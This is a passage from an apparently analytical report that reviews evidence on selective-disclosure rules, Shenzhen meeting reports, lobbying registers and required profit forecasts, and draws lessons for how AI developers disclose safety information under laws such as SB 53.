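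Some analysts responded by doing more research. Partha Mohanram and Shyam Sunder compared forecasts from October 1999 to December 2001 and found that accuracy had not fallen, according to Kellogg Insight's *Savvy Financial Analysts Adapt to Regulation 'Fair Disclosure'* (2007). The large brokerages lost their advantage, although their star analysts kept theirs. The information that analysts found on their own improved, while the quality of what companies told everyone stayed the same. Sunder gives the example of an analyst who can no longer get sales figures from a contact inside a retailer and instead visits its shops and counts the customers.

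Mohanram and Sunder also found analysts moving towards companies with less coverage, which seems to contradict the losses Gomes and his co-authors found. Much of the difference probably comes from the samples. Mohanram and Sunder included only companies with at least four forecasts both before and after the rule, which would leave out many of the smallest companies.

None of the four outcomes quite covers the analyst in the shop, because the market learns something even though he isn't talking to the company. Outsiders can do the same with AI to a limited extent, since anyone can test a released model, but they have no equivalent way to find out whether the developer's staff follow its safety procedures.

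### The Siebel ruling

The text of the rule changed little after 2000, but companies' fear of the SEC did, which gave researchers a second experiment. In the rule's first years, the SEC brought six cases and settled them all. Then it took Siebel Systems, a software company, to court. The SEC had already issued an order against Siebel over a November 2001 disclosure by its chief executive. The new case concerned its finance chief, Kenneth Goldman, and two private events in New York in April 2003.

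Ali, Durney and colleagues (2025) describe the case in *Managers' Private Communications with Analysts*. Siebel had been publicly gloomy about its business, but Goldman was more optimistic at a one-to-one meeting with the fund manager Alliance Capital Management and at an invitation-only dinner given by the bank Morgan Stanley. Two Alliance portfolio managers, whose funds had not held the stock for about a year, promptly ordered 114,200 shares. A Morgan Stanley salesman told a client that "the body language was positive". Siebel's share price rose 8%, on nearly twice the usual trading volume.

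On 1 September 2005 a federal judge in New York dismissed the case, finding that Goldman's private remarks were equivalent in substance to what Siebel had already published. The judge also found that the rule did not bar executives from sounding optimistic or pessimistic about public facts, and that a jump in the share price could not by itself prove that a remark was material. The ruling made it much safer for executives to convey tone, a form of soft information, in private.

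If companies then told analysts more, the analysts' reports should have contained more news and moved share prices further. Ali and colleagues tested this on 3,065 stocks over the 505 trading days from September 2004 to August 2006, about 1.5 million daily returns in all. They used absolute returns, so a 2% fall counted the same as a 2% rise. They compared the days around an analyst's forecast or recommendation with other days, leaving out reports within two days of an announcement by the company.

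In the year before the ruling, the average stock moved by 1.45% on a day with no company announcement and no analyst report, and by 1.49% around a report. In the year after, the figures were 1.47% and 1.60%. The extra movement around reports roughly tripled, from 0.04 to 0.13 percentage points, but it started from a very low base. For comparison, companies' own announcements added 0.76 points.

A rise after September 2005 could have had a cause other than the ruling, so Ali and colleagues repeated the test using placebo dates with no ruling. They also looked at foreign companies whose shares trade in the United States through certificates called American depositary receipts. Regulation Fair Disclosure does not apply to these companies, so a weaker threat of enforcement should not have affected them.

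| Comparison | Change in the extra price movement around analysts' reports, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Year before and year after the ruling | +0.09 |
| Four months before and after the ruling | +0.08 |
| Four months before and after a placebo date, 1 January 2005 | −0.02, not significant |
| Four months before and after a placebo date, 1 May 2006 | −0.02, not significant |
| Foreign companies outside the rule, year before and after | −0.01, not significant |
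| American companies minus foreign companies | +0.10 |
| September 2005 to September 2009, against the year before the ruling | +0.19 |
| September 2009 to December 2019, against the year before the ruling | 0.00 |

The placebo dates are good evidence against a steady upward trend. The foreign comparison is weaker than it looks, because it rests on about 190 foreign stocks and the difference only just reaches statistical significance. The two groups also seem to have been diverging for other reasons. On days without announcements or reports, price movements grew by 0.18 points among the foreign stocks and by 0.02 points among the American ones. This divergence makes the difference-in-differences estimate hard to rely on.

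More specific tests suggest that the effect came from private meetings. The effect was 0.12 points larger in reports where the analyst mentioned a recent meeting with management, although these made up only about 2% of the total. It was also 0.17 points larger in reports that appeared just before a company published information under the rule. A general rise in the quality of analysts' work would not obviously produce this pattern.

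Ali and colleagues also sent a survey to 307 lawyers who specialised in the rule and got 60 usable answers. The researchers told the lawyers that analysts' reports had become more informative and asked them why. The lawyers thought the most likely reason was that managers had unintentionally revealed more through hints and tone, but gave it an average of only 1.4 on a scale from 0 to 4. They gave an average of 0.5 to the possibility that managers had deliberately told analysts more in plain words. One of three lawyers the researchers interviewed had told clients after the ruling to "kind of relax", though another still wanted clients to give the same numbers in private as in public.

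The SEC resumed enforcing the rule in September 2009, with a case against the finance chief of American Commercial Lines, a barge company, and brought two more cases in 2010. The Siebel effect disappeared at about the same time. Fear of enforcement may explain this, but so may the end of the financial crisis, which fell within the four years before enforcement resumed. Analysts' reports may matter more in a panic, and markets were more volatile in those years. From 2005 to 2009, the typical daily price movement on days without news was 0.71 points larger than in the year before the ruling. In the following decade, it was 0.09 points larger than in that year. Ali and colleagues acknowledge that other events make the long-run effect difficult to measure and call for further work on why it faded. The crisis cannot explain the rise in the first year after the ruling, because that year ended in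 August 2006, before the crisis began.

Allee, Bushee and colleagues (2022), in *Did the Siebel Systems Case Limit the SEC's Ability to Enforce Regulation Fair Disclosure?*, reached a similar conclusion by looking at who sold shares before bad news. They extended a test from Ke, Petroni and Yu (2008), *The Effect of Regulation FD on Transient Institutional Investors' Trading Behavior*. Before the rule, transient institutions, which are funds that trade often and hold shares briefly, sold unusually heavily in the quarter before a company's earnings fell sharply, as though someone had warned them. This unusual selling stopped from 2001 to 2004 but returned after the Siebel ruling, as Allee (2019) explains in a summary of the same title.

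Before 2000, some companies let anyone join their conference calls and others admitted only invited analysts and investors. The heavy selling returned only at companies that had restricted their calls, which were presumably the most inclined to disclose selectively. This makes the result more convincing, because the financial crisis would have affected both kinds of company. The selling also returned only at companies that attended investor conferences, where executives commonly meet investors in private.

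Only some of the investors who had lost private information regained it. Before the rule, both large and small shareholders among transient institutions sold ahead of bad news, but after the ruling only the large ones did. Allee suggests that managers would still take a legal risk for a large shareholder but not for a small one. A weakly enforced ban may therefore concentrate private disclosure among fewer people than no ban would.

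Ali and colleagues find more good news reaching analysts, while Allee and colleagues find more bad news reaching investors. Both could be right, because managers who publish optimistic statements risk lawsuits if things go badly, so they may prefer to let an analyst express the optimism, while a large shareholder would be more grateful for a warning. The two teams also disagree about when enforcement revived. Allee and colleagues report that the SEC had already resumed enforcement in 2007, though with only two minor actions in four years, which makes 2009 a less clear turning point.

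The SEC did not enforce the rule heavily, even in its more active years. Bengtzen, in *Private Investor Meetings in Public Firms*, counted 13 cases by early 2017. Twelve ended in settlements with low penalties, typically paid by the company rather than the executives responsible, and the other was Siebel. He argues that the rule should not be expected to deter anyone, partly because of how the SEC wrote it. Under the rule, the executive who makes a remark usually decides whether it was material, and the investor who hears a slip may trade on it before the company publishes. When the company publishes, it does not have to reveal that a slip occurred or who benefited.

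Bengtzen describes a billion-dollar business, called corporate access, in which professional investors still pay brokers for introductions to company managers. Investor relations officers average more than 230 private meetings a year, according to a survey that Ali and colleagues cite. Before 2000, an analyst might have received the same information by telephone and passed it on to clients, so some of this private communication appears to have moved from analysts to investors. The total may also have grown, but there is no comparable count from before the rule to check this against.

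### Recipients outside the ban

If a ban covers only some listeners, the exempt ones should become more important. Credit rating agencies, which grade how likely companies are to repay their debts, were exempt from the rule for its first ten years. Companies could still give them material information for setting a rating if the agency published the rating, while share analysts lost that access.

Jorion, Liu and Shi (2005), in *Informational effects of regulation FD*, found that share prices reacted much more strongly to credit rating upgrades and downgrades after the rule took effect. This does not show that companies told the rating agencies, which were exempt from the rule, any more than before. An agency given the same briefing as in 1999 could still have moved share prices more, because analysts no longer had the news first.

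Congress ended the exemption through the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, and the SEC's *Removal from Regulation FD of the Exemption for Credit Rating Agencies* (2010) put the change into effect on 4 October. *Are Bond Ratings Informative?* (Ederington, Goh and colleagues, 2018) found that share prices then stopped reacting significantly to rating changes, while bond prices reacted as before. The paper attributes the continued reaction in bond prices to regulations that push banks, pension funds and insurers towards highly rated bonds. When an agency downgrades a bond, some of these institutions have to sell it even if the downgrade contains no new information.

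Ashiq Ali, Ningzhong Li and Hoyoun Kyung examined the timing of rating downgrades from 2006 to 2014 in *How Dodd-Frank's Revision to Reg FD Affects the Timing of Credit Rating Issuance* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017). They found that after the revision, agencies were more likely to downgrade a company within five days of its earnings announcement. They infer that companies had become less willing to share bad news privately and that agencies were waiting for the public figures. Investors therefore got warnings later, which is the opposite of what Congress wanted.

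Together, these results look like an experiment and its reversal, since the agencies gained influence when they alone kept private access and lost it when the exemption ended. But it is doubtful that ending the exemption removed that access. The law firm Gibson Dunn's *Repeal of Credit Ratings Agency Exemption from Regulation FD* (2010) advised companies that they need not change how they dealt with registered agencies. A 2006 law had removed these agencies from the category of investment advisers, so the ban no longer covered them even without an exemption. The SEC noted that the separate exemption for anyone who signs a confidentiality agreement also remained. Gibson Dunn advised the rating agency Moody's and so had an interest in this reading, but the legal argument seems strong.

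There are two possible explanations for why markets changed so much after such a small change in the law. Managers who did not want to share bad news may have used the legal uncertainty as a reason not to. Ali, Li and Kyung favour this explanation, and if they are right, legal doubt alone was enough to reduce private disclosure. Alternatively, ratings may have got worse. The Dodd-Frank Act also made agencies more liable for inaccurate ratings, and researchers cited by Ederington and colleagues found that agencies responded with lower ratings and more false warnings. Share traders would then have had good reason to ignore ratings, however much companies told the agencies in private.

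### What prices can reveal about a conversation

Almost all of these findings are inferences from prices, trades and forecasts. Direct records of what people say in investor meetings are rare, and most come from one or two companies. A price movement shows that an analyst's report contained something the market did not know, but not whether the analyst heard it from the finance director or worked it out by counting customers.

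Prices also cannot show whether a conversation was legal. If a fund trades well after a private meeting, its manager may have heard a material fact or may have legally combined an immaterial one with other information. Campbell, Twedt and Whipple, in *Did Regulation FD Prevent Selective Disclosure?*, tried to avoid this problem by studying information that companies published specifically to comply with the rule. Of the abnormal trading in the hour before and the hour after each release, they found that 20% took place in the hour before. For important bad news, prices also fell before the release, so someone evidently knew in advance. But corporate insiders and large traders accounted for about half of the early trading, and insiders can learn what their own company is about to announce without a private meeting.

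Share prices also don't reflect information that traders do not care about. A developer might start or stop telling an investor how its safety team reviews experiments without moving its share price. A study of share prices would therefore be a reasonable way to detect private hints about a delayed product, but a poor way to detect changes in candour about safety. It also could not be used for a company without traded shares.

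### Why a ban is not a duty to publish

Regulation Fair Disclosure allows a company to tell no one, but SB 53 requires a developer to publish its framework even if it never meets an investor. In the earlier example, the company that would gain 3 from informing analysts and lose 5 to competitors goes silent when selective disclosure is banned. If it must publish, it takes a net loss of 2 and the public learns something, unless the company can satisfy the law with vague wording or redactions.

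Wang's explanation of which companies went silent therefore applies to AI developers better than her estimate of one half, which does not predict how many of them will stop talking. AI developers have many facts that would help competitors, and when the law does not require them to publish these, they will weigh the competitive harm much as the companies she studied did. Unlike those companies, though, they may still share such facts privately.

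In the Siebel studies, when the threat of enforcement weakened, the effect of analysts' reports grew by 0.04 points less at companies that gave public earnings guidance quarter after quarter than at other companies. This fits the idea that public disclosure replaces private disclosure, but the result is only weakly significant. These companies had also chosen to guide in public, and managers who prefer to speak publicly would probably say less in private anyway.

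The Siebel case may be more useful for showing how a published document can restrict conversation. The SEC built its complaint on the contrast between Siebel's gloomy public statement and what Goldman said over dinner, and it would have had little basis for a complaint without the public statement. SB 53 gives officials a similar point of comparison, because if a developer publishes one risk threshold and mentions a different one in a meeting, somebody can notice the difference. The judge in New York allowed an executive to sound more cheerful than his company's press releases, but no court has yet decided how far an AI developer's private assurances may differ from its published framework.

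## Rules that make private meetings public: Shenzhen companies and lobbying registers

Regulation Fair Disclosure limits what an executive may say in a private meeting but lets the meeting stay secret, while other rules make it public. Since July 2012, the Shenzhen Stock Exchange, one of China's two main share markets, has required companies to publish an account of each meeting with investors or analysts within two trading days. In Washington and Brussels, public registers show who lobbies the government, and the European Commission also publishes which of its officials those lobbyists have met.

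### The Shenzhen rule

In 2006 the Shenzhen exchange proposed guidelines, modelled on Regulation Fair Disclosure, that recommended companies name the participants in private meetings in their regular financial reports. In July 2007 it made these records compulsory for companies on its main board, and by 2009 most Shenzhen companies were providing them (Ru, Zheng and Zou, 2022, *Public Disclosure of Private Meetings*). Under this first rule, outsiders could still wait several months for the next report to learn that a meeting had taken place.

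The 2012 rule cut the wait to two trading days and required more detail. A company must post the date and place of the meeting, the institutions and people who came, the staff who received them and the topics they discussed. Before 2012 most companies had named only the visiting institutions.

Studies of the 2012 rule therefore measure what happened when disclosure became faster and fuller. Companies did not have to record the meetings before 2007, so nobody can measure what happened when the meetings first stopped being secret.

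Companies listed in Shanghai, China's other main exchange, can serve as a comparison group in difference-in-differences studies because they operate in the same economy but did not have to follow the rule. In July 2013, however, Shanghai opened a similar website and encouraged its companies to use it. Some may have adopted the practice voluntarily, which would make the rule's effect look smaller than it was. Shanghai companies also kept no public record of earlier meetings, so researchers can compare share prices on the two exchanges but not the number of meetings before and after the rule.

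### More visitors and more good news

Bowen, Dutta and colleagues used the Shanghai comparison in *Does Stricter Disclosure Regulation of Private Meetings Improve the Information Environment?* and found that the rule had made Shenzhen share prices more volatile and worse at reflecting information about what companies were worth. This happened both around private meetings and around the earnings announcements that followed them.

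More mutual funds attended the meetings after the rule, and about 90% of those attending owned little or none of the company's stock. These funds were especially likely to attend when the news was good. The researchers attribute this to China's limits on short selling. A fund that owns no shares can buy some on good news, but the limits make it hard to profit from a falling price after bad news.

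Companies seem to have adapted to this audience. The published accounts became more positive in tone and the market reacted to them more strongly, but good news from a meeting predicted the company's later earnings less accurately. Bowen and colleagues conclude that at least some companies had turned private meetings into promotional events and were holding back bad news. In Farrell and Gibbons's model, something similar happens when a speaker who can be honest only with a small audience has to address a large one.

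It is less certain that the conversations themselves changed. Companies write the published accounts, so they could make an account more cheerful by leaving out the awkward parts of the same conversation. The market would also naturally react more strongly once everyone could read the account within days. The weaker link with later earnings is better evidence of promotion, but it could also result from how companies wrote up their meetings.

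Companies still shared some bad news in the meetings. Bowen, Dutta and colleagues (2023) found in *Blockholder Mutual Fund Participation in Private In‐House Meetings* that funds with large shareholdings had more access to Shenzhen meetings than other funds did. Top managers were more likely to attend these funds' meetings, especially when the news was bad. Large holders who heard bad news from top managers were less likely to sell, and the share price was steadier afterwards. Companies may have promoted themselves to newcomers while remaining franker with their main owners, much as American managers were with large shareholders after the Siebel ruling.

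### Analysts who can see a rival's visit

Publishing a guest list also informs people who were not at the meeting. Ru and colleagues studied what analysts did when they could quickly see that a rival had visited a company. Analysts might take the visit as a sign that there was something worth learning, or that the rival had already learned it.

The researchers compared 2009–2011 with 2013–2015, using 791 Shenzhen companies and 4,104 analysts. For each week, they split the companies an analyst already covered into those a rival had visited and those no rival had, then checked whether the analyst visited each company in the following weeks. The comparison group was other Shenzhen companies in the same week, which avoids the problem of missing Shanghai records.

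Before the rule, a rival's visit raised the chance that an analyst would visit the same company within four weeks by 1.0 percentage point. After the rule, it raised the chance by only about 0.2 points, so analysts had largely stopped following their rivals, though they were not avoiding the companies their rivals visited. The fall of 0.8 points is large compared with the average chance of a visit, which was 3.3%.

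The decline was greater when the earlier visitor was a star analyst or had visited the company recently, and so had probably learned more. Analysts also turned to other companies in the same industry. When another 10% of a company's industry peers received a visit in a given week, an analyst's chance of visiting that company within four weeks rose by about 0.3 percentage points more than it had before the rule. Forecasts for these unvisited companies became more accurate.

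The guest list seems to have mattered more than the summary of topics. Ru and colleagues found no sign that analysts who stayed away made better forecasts after reading the summaries, even when companies gave more detail, so the summaries did not replace the meetings for them. These analysts visited less because a competitor had already met the company.

The decline might also have occurred because companies combined several requests into one meeting, which would leave them fewer reports to write. After the rule, the average company hosted fewer visits, with more brokerages at each. But the result was just as strong when the researchers removed companies whose meetings had grown unusually large. When they looked only at visits by a single analyst, the four-week effect fell to 0.5 points and the two-week effect was no longer statistically significant. Combined meetings may explain part of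 the decline, though the researchers note that a visit by several analysts should also deter rivals more. Either way, a count of meetings would have shown contact falling even though more people attended each one.

A later version of the study, *Public Disclosure of Private Meetings* (2025), also finds a fall in prompt follow-up visits but changes some of the longer-term findings. The 2022 draft reported that analysts visited the companies less for a full year, but the later version finds no change beyond eight weeks. However, analysts who did not make a follow-up visit were more likely to drop the company altogether. The 2022 draft also found no clear harm to what the market knew about visited companies. The later version finds that forecasts and prices became less informative just after a visit, but not over the longer term.

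### Fewer crashes, narrower spreads and stricter audits

In *Disclosure of investor relationship activities and stock crash risk*, Zhou, Ding and colleagues (2024) studied the years 2009 to 2017 and found that the rule reduced the risk of a sudden collapse in a company's share price. The effect was stronger where insiders knew much more than outsiders.

*Public access to in-house meeting reports and stock liquidity* (2024) examined the bid-ask spread, the gap between the prices at which a dealer buys and sells a share. Dealers widen this gap when they fear trading with someone better informed. The study found that publishing meeting reports reduced the part of the spread due to this fear, especially when a report differed from those of the previous 90 days. Its data cover only 2014 to 2017, so they contain no period before the rule.

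Auditors also appear to have used the reports. According to *Disclosed Analyst Corporate Site Visits, Audit Adjustments*, they made larger corrections to companies' draft accounts after the rule where visitors had discussed accounting or the company's future, but not where visitors had discussed non-financial matters. The corrected accounts were of higher quality and less likely to need restating. Auditors also made larger corrections at other companies in the same industry when they or colleagues in their firm had an affected client.

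Some of these results conflict less than they appear to. Bowen and colleagues measured how much information prices reflect, whereas the spread depends on whether some traders know more than others. If a rule leaves everyone equally ill-informed, dealers are less likely to trade against someone who knows more than they do, so the spread narrows even though prices reflect less information. Auditors could also benefit from reports that did not help rival analysts. An auditor who reads that a manager promised strong sales can ask to see the orders, but an analyst who did not attend the meeting cannot check the claim that way.

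The disagreement over bad news is harder to resolve. Share prices tend to crash when a company can no longer hide its problems. If companies began withholding bad news after 2012, as Bowen and colleagues believe, crashes should have become more likely, but Zhou and colleagues found that they became less likely. Stricter audits may have forced companies to reveal the bad news in their accounts, or large shareholders may have heard it and stayed calm. Neither study tests these explanations.

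China's stock market also crashed in 2015, during the periods several of the studies cover. Shenzhen has more small and technology companies than Shanghai, so the crash may have affected the two exchanges differently. The evidence that the rule changed who attended meetings is therefore stronger than the evidence about whether it made the market better or worse informed.

### Calls that nobody reports

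The rule covers conference calls and telephone interviews as well as visits, so a company that moved sensitive investor conversations to the telephone and didn't report them would often be in breach. The exchange would find it harder to detect a quick call that neither side regards as a meeting.

No one knows how much contact moved this way. Bowen and colleagues expected large shareholders to want fewer of the published meetings, partly because they had other private channels, but did not measure those channels. Large shareholders kept their access to the published meetings, but they may also have used the private channels. Ru and colleagues left calls out of their analysis, so an analyst who telephoned instead of making a follow-up visit would look like one who had lost interest.

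Researchers rely on the companies' own reports, which omit unreported contact. Independent records would help. Ru and colleagues cite a study by Choy and Hope that used New York taxi journeys to infer when analysts visited companies, although taxi records don't capture telephone calls.

### What American lobbyists must register

The US Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 puts the duty to disclose on lobbyists and the organisations that employ them. A person has to register only if a client or employer pays them, they make more than one lobbying contact, and lobbying, including preparation, takes up at least 20% of the time they spend working for that client. Someone who works 100 hours for a client in a quarter and spends 19 of them preparing for and making calls to senators can legally stay off the register.

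Reports under the Act list the client, the issues, the money involved, and the agencies or house of Congress the lobbyist contacted. They do not record individual meetings or what anyone said, so the register reveals much less than a Shenzhen meeting report.

After a corruption scandal involving the lobbyist Jack Abramoff, Congress tightened the lobbying rules with the Honest Leadership and Open Government Act of 2007. The Congressional Research Service's *The Lobbying Disclosure Act at 20* (2015) describes the changes. Lobbyists had to report every three months instead of every six, file within 20 days of the period's end instead of 45, and disclose certain political contributions. The law kept the 20% test but applied it to three months of work at a time. It also banned gifts to members of Congress and their staff, and made former members and senior staff wait longer before lobbying.

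Enforcement was light. The Government Accountability Office checks a sample of the reports that lobbyists file, but does not have to look for people who failed to register. In 2014 the Office of Congressional Ethics referred a case of non-registration to prosecutors. News reports described it as the first such referral since the Act began.

### Did lobbyists leave the register and keep working?

Many lobbyists left the register soon after the 2007 law. HuffPost's *Obama's Anti-Lobbyist Policies Not Pushing Lobbying Underground After All* (2010) reports that 548 ended their registrations in 2007, 3,627 in 2008 and 1,467 in 2009. Two watchdog groups, the Center for Responsive Politics and OMB Watch, had blamed President Obama's restrictions on hiring lobbyists into government. They withdrew the claim when they realised that most of the departures had come before he took office, and suggested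 that the 2007 law was the more likely cause.

The fall in registered lobbyists after 2008 does not prove that thousands kept lobbying without registering. HuffPost's *No Less Lobbying, But Less Disclosure In Obama's First Year* reported that when the 2007 law introduced criminal penalties, ethics lawyers advised anyone who might be lobbying to register. Some of those who later left the register may not have needed to be on it. New people were also joining, with a record 6,509 new registrations in 2009. The financial crisis may also have left clients with less money for lobbyists.

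Tracking where the departing lobbyists went is more revealing. Dan Auble of the Center for Responsive Politics traced a later group and found that at least 46% were still at the same firm, according to *Lobbying Moves into the Shadows* (2013). Roll Call's *Lobbying Without a Trace* (2013) reported that many of them continued to influence public policy. But keeping the same employer is weak evidence of doing the same work, since a lobbyist can move into management or start writing policy papers. Auble's figure makes continued lobbying plausible for about half of those who left, but it doesn't show how many continued.

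The political scientists Timothy LaPira and Herschel Thomas tried to count everyone who was trying to influence policy, including people who had never registered. They drew a random sample of 367 people from a commercial directory of 31,967 names and researched each one online. LaPira's slides, *Shadow Lobbyists*, give the results for the 285 people they classified as lobbyists:

| Status in 2012 | People in the sample | Share | Estimated number in Washington |
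|---|---|---|---|
| Registered and active | 136 | 47.7% | 11,850 |
| Registered earlier but inactive | 52 | 18.2% | 4,531 |
| Unregistered | 97 | 34.0% | 8,452 |

The estimate for active registered lobbyists was within 5% of the official count of 12,389, which suggests that the sample was representative. In *Estimating the Size & Nature of the Lobbying Industry in Washington*, LaPira puts total spending at $6.7 billion, about twice the $3.3 billion that lobbyists disclosed. The $6.7 billion estimate is much less reliable than the headcount because LaPira assumes that an unregistered lobbyist accounts for as much spending as a registered one, about $268,000 a year. People who lobby for less than a fifth of their time presumably account for less.

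LaPira and Thomas also used a broad definition. People who write reports or run publicity campaigns may influence policy without contacting an official, and the Act doesn't require them to register. The survey shows that the register misses a large part of the influence industry, but because the survey covers only one year, it cannot show whether the 2007 law made that part grow.

d'Este, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2023), in *Shadow Lobbyists*, come closer to answering that question. They looked for former members of Congress and congressional staff who joined lobbying firms without registering. One example is Thomas Daschle, a former Senate leader who became a "policy advisor" at the law firm Alston and Bird. The firm's lobbying revenue rose from $2.6 million in 2004 to $6.6 million in 2005, but Daschle did not register as a lobbyist until 2016.

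The researchers found that a firm's lobbying revenue rose by 10% to 20% when an unregistered former official joined, mainly because the firm gained clients. A typical registered lobbyist brings in about as much. If the newcomers really spent less than 20% of their time on lobbying, they matched registered lobbyists in a fifth of the hours. They may have been exceptionally valuable, or some of them may have been breaking the rule.

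Revenue rose when the former officials arrived, although firms did not hire a similar wave of registered lobbyists at the same time. Other unregistered employees had no comparable effect. These results count against the explanation that growing firms hired former officials because business was already improving. They do not show whether the former officials lobbied anyone, since a famous name may attract clients by itself.

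Very few of these unregistered former officials worked at large lobbying firms before 2005, and their number grew strongly from 2007. The source of the career data was founded only in 2006, which could have created a false increase, so the researchers checked about 300 staff who had left Congress between 2004 and 2007 and concluded that the increase was real. By 2012, the large firms that employed unregistered former officials had about 11 of them for every 100 registered ones.

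D'Este and colleagues identified only 104 such people across all lobbying firms. LaPira and Thomas estimated that almost 13,000 people were influencing policy without disclosing it, but the two studies measured different things. D'Este and colleagues left out companies' own lobbyists, think tanks, strategy consultancies, and anyone who had not worked in Congress.

The evidence supports the view that many people do lobbying work without registering, and that one well-connected group of them grew after 2007. It does not show that disclosure requirements caused them to avoid registering. The 2007 law added reports and waiting periods at the same time, and Obama's 2009 restrictions gave anyone who wanted a government job another reason not to be a registered lobbyist. d'Este and colleagues say that these measures made registering more damaging to a career. Someone willing to file quarterly reports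 might still have avoided registering because it could block their next job.

### Meetings published in Brussels

The European Commission puts more of the duty to disclose on officials. Since December 2014, commissioners, their close advisers and the heads of departments have had to publish their meetings with lobbyists within two weeks, giving the date, place, organisation and topic, EUbusiness reported. The rule covered about 400 people. In January 2025 the Commission extended it to all its managers, about 1,500 people, according to The Good Lobby's *The European Commission increases transparency*. They must also publish minutes with the main points and any conclusions.

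Before this extension, the European Court of Auditors examined how lobbying contacts went unpublished. Most staff below the top rank did not have to publish their meetings or check that a visitor was on the register. The Commission did not count one-to-one telephone conversations as meetings, and the rules did not cover emails or unplanned encounters. A lobbyist could therefore avoid publicity by telephoning a commissioner or visiting a head of unit. The auditors did not measure how often lobbyists used these routes.

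The 2025 rules closed much of the gap for managers but left other gaps. The European Commission's *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/3082* (2024) exempts spontaneous meetings, meetings that form part of an administrative procedure under EU law, and meetings in which an organisation responds to a specific request from the Commission for facts, data or expertise. Because the AI Office is part of the Commission, a developer that meets the Office's managers to answer their question about a model's test results need not appear in the published list.

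The number of published meetings has risen sharply. Transparency International EU's *New data, more corporate access* counted 5,813 in the early months of the Commission that took office in December 2024, against 2,183 in a similar period of the previous one. But the new rules covered about 1,100 more officials, and the earlier period began in December 2019, so it probably ran into the first pandemic lockdowns. In the European Parliament, Porche (2025), in *MEPs and their lobby meetings, one year in*, found more than 30,000 published meetings in a year, an increase of 314%, after the duty to publish meetings was extended from a few influential members to all of them. Much of the rise in both institutions must come from people reporting meetings that they would previously have kept private, but nobody has separated this from a real increase in lobbying.

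The Good Lobby, a campaign group, complains in *Meeting minutes charade* (2025) that the Commission's minutes often reveal almost nothing, even for a meeting between a Commission vice-president and Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook. It draws on reporting by the investigative outlet Follow the Money. The Commission also withholds the names of the people who attend for an organisation, whereas Shenzhen companies have to publish them.

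Officials do not always publish their contacts, even when the rules seem to require more openness. Two groups that campaign against the tobacco industry found at least eight meetings or exchanges with tobacco companies in 2023 and 2024 that officials had not fully disclosed, according to EU Reporter's *EU officials' contacts with tobacco industry under scrutiny* (2025). Eight is few compared with the thousands of published meetings, but the true number may be higher because outside groups can find only contacts that left some trace.

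### Which contacts shrink, grow or change in tone

The clearest reduction in either case was in analysts' follow-up visits to Shenzhen companies, and it was caused by competition between analysts. Competition is unlikely to reduce regulators' meetings in the same way, because a regulator does not lose an advantage when another regulator has already met the same company. If two agencies could see each other's meetings with an AI developer, they might share notes and hold fewer meetings, or one agency's meeting might prompt the other to ask for its own.

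In Shenzhen, publication increased attendance by outsiders, such as funds with no shares in the company, who had the most to gain from learning that meetings were available. In Washington, the group that grew was insiders who were valued for their contacts and had reason to avoid the register. The difference is probably due largely to how the rules define a contact. A Shenzhen company has to report a meeting whoever attends, so visitors can't avoid disclosure by changing their job titles. American lobbyists can avoid registering by lobbying slightly less, or claiming to, because nobody checks their hours.

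The positive reports from Shenzhen and the empty minutes from Brussels suggest that when a meeting becomes public, the written account is the first thing to become less informative. In both places, a participant or their employer writes the account. Empty minutes can follow either a frank conversation or an uninformative one, so they don't show whether officials are learning less. The Shenzhen evidence shows a little more because it compares what companies chose to reveal with their later earnings, and good news became a worse guide to those earnings. A similar test for AI developers would compare their published accounts of safety meetings with later incidents, but it would need far more meetings and incidents than a handful of companies could provide.

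## Required forecasts and private contact with investors

Lobbying registers and Shenzhen's meeting reports cover past events. The AI laws also require statements about the future, such as the safeguards a developer will add when a model crosses a risk threshold. The closest parallel in finance is a duty to publish forecasts.

An honest forecast can still turn out wrong, which makes it riskier to publish than a report on the past. A company can protect itself by giving a wide range, forecasting low, or describing a trend without a figure. Each of these gives investors a reason to ask managers privately which end of the range is more likely, how much caution they built in, or what figure they have in mind.

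| Country | What a listed company publishes | When |
|---|---|---|
| China | A profit forecast, if it expects a loss, a return to profit, or a change in profit of at least 50% | Within a month after the end of the year concerned |
| Japan | A forecast of the coming year's sales, profit and dividends | With its results for the year just ended |
| United States | A discussion of known trends likely to affect its business, with or without figures | In prospectuses and regular reports |

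No study appears to have counted site visits, analyst interviews or private calls before and after any of these duties began. China's 50% trigger dates from 2001 and the rule took its present form in 2006, according to *Information Externalities of Corporate Earnings Disclosures* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026). Shenzhen companies did not have to record their meetings until 2007, too late for a before-and-after comparison. In Japan almost every listed company publishes forecasts, which leaves no comparison group. The nearest evidence comes from studies of analysts' behaviour, enforcement cases and the forecasts themselves.

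### Profit warnings in China

Chinese forecasts are less forward-looking than the name suggests, because they are due in January, after the year they cover has ended, when managers are estimating accounts they have not yet finished. By 31 January 2026, 2,956 companies, or 54% of those listed, had published forecasts for 2025. The carmaker SAIC expected a profit of 9 to 11 billion yuan, and Air China expected a loss of 1.3 to 1.9 billion yuan.

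Some forecasts are badly wrong even at this late stage. Liu and colleagues classed about 11% of the forecast events they studied from 2019 to 2022 as inflated, because the company predicted good results and then made a loss, or because its forecast exceeded its actual profit by more than 20%. They also found that small businesses near a listed company bought more supplies in the week after it published unexpectedly good news, but not when the forecast was inflated. Published forecasts therefore give useful information to people who would never get a private meeting, but this finding does not show that anyone who used to get meetings stopped asking for them.

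Required forecasts also seem to encourage voluntary ones. Huang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *The effects of a mixed approach toward management earnings forecasts*, found that Chinese companies issued more voluntary forecasts after periods when they had to forecast, apparently because managers became used to it.

*Mandatory and voluntary information disclosure and the effects on financial analysts* (Wang, Han and Gao, 2015) used data from 2006 to 2010 and found that analysts were less likely to follow companies that issued required warnings than companies that volunteered forecasts. Analysts' own predictions were also less accurate for the companies with required warnings, and analysts disagreed more. Companies have to issue these warnings when they are losing money or their profits are swinging widely, which makes them hard to predict and unattractive to cover. This is a likelier explanation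 for the lower coverage than the warnings replacing private contact, because warnings that answered analysts' questions should have led to good predictions. The number of analysts is also only a rough guide to private contact, since an analyst may cover a company without ever speaking to its managers.

Private guidance has continued alongside the duty to publish forecasts. Companies like to beat analysts' forecasts, so managers have a reason to talk them down before the results come out. *Expectation management through private interactions* (Hu and Li, 2025) found that, at Chinese companies with strong incentives to do this, analysts who attended private meetings cut their forecasts more steeply than analysts who did not. The guidance worked better when the meeting took place after the end of the financial year, which is also when companies' required forecasts come out.

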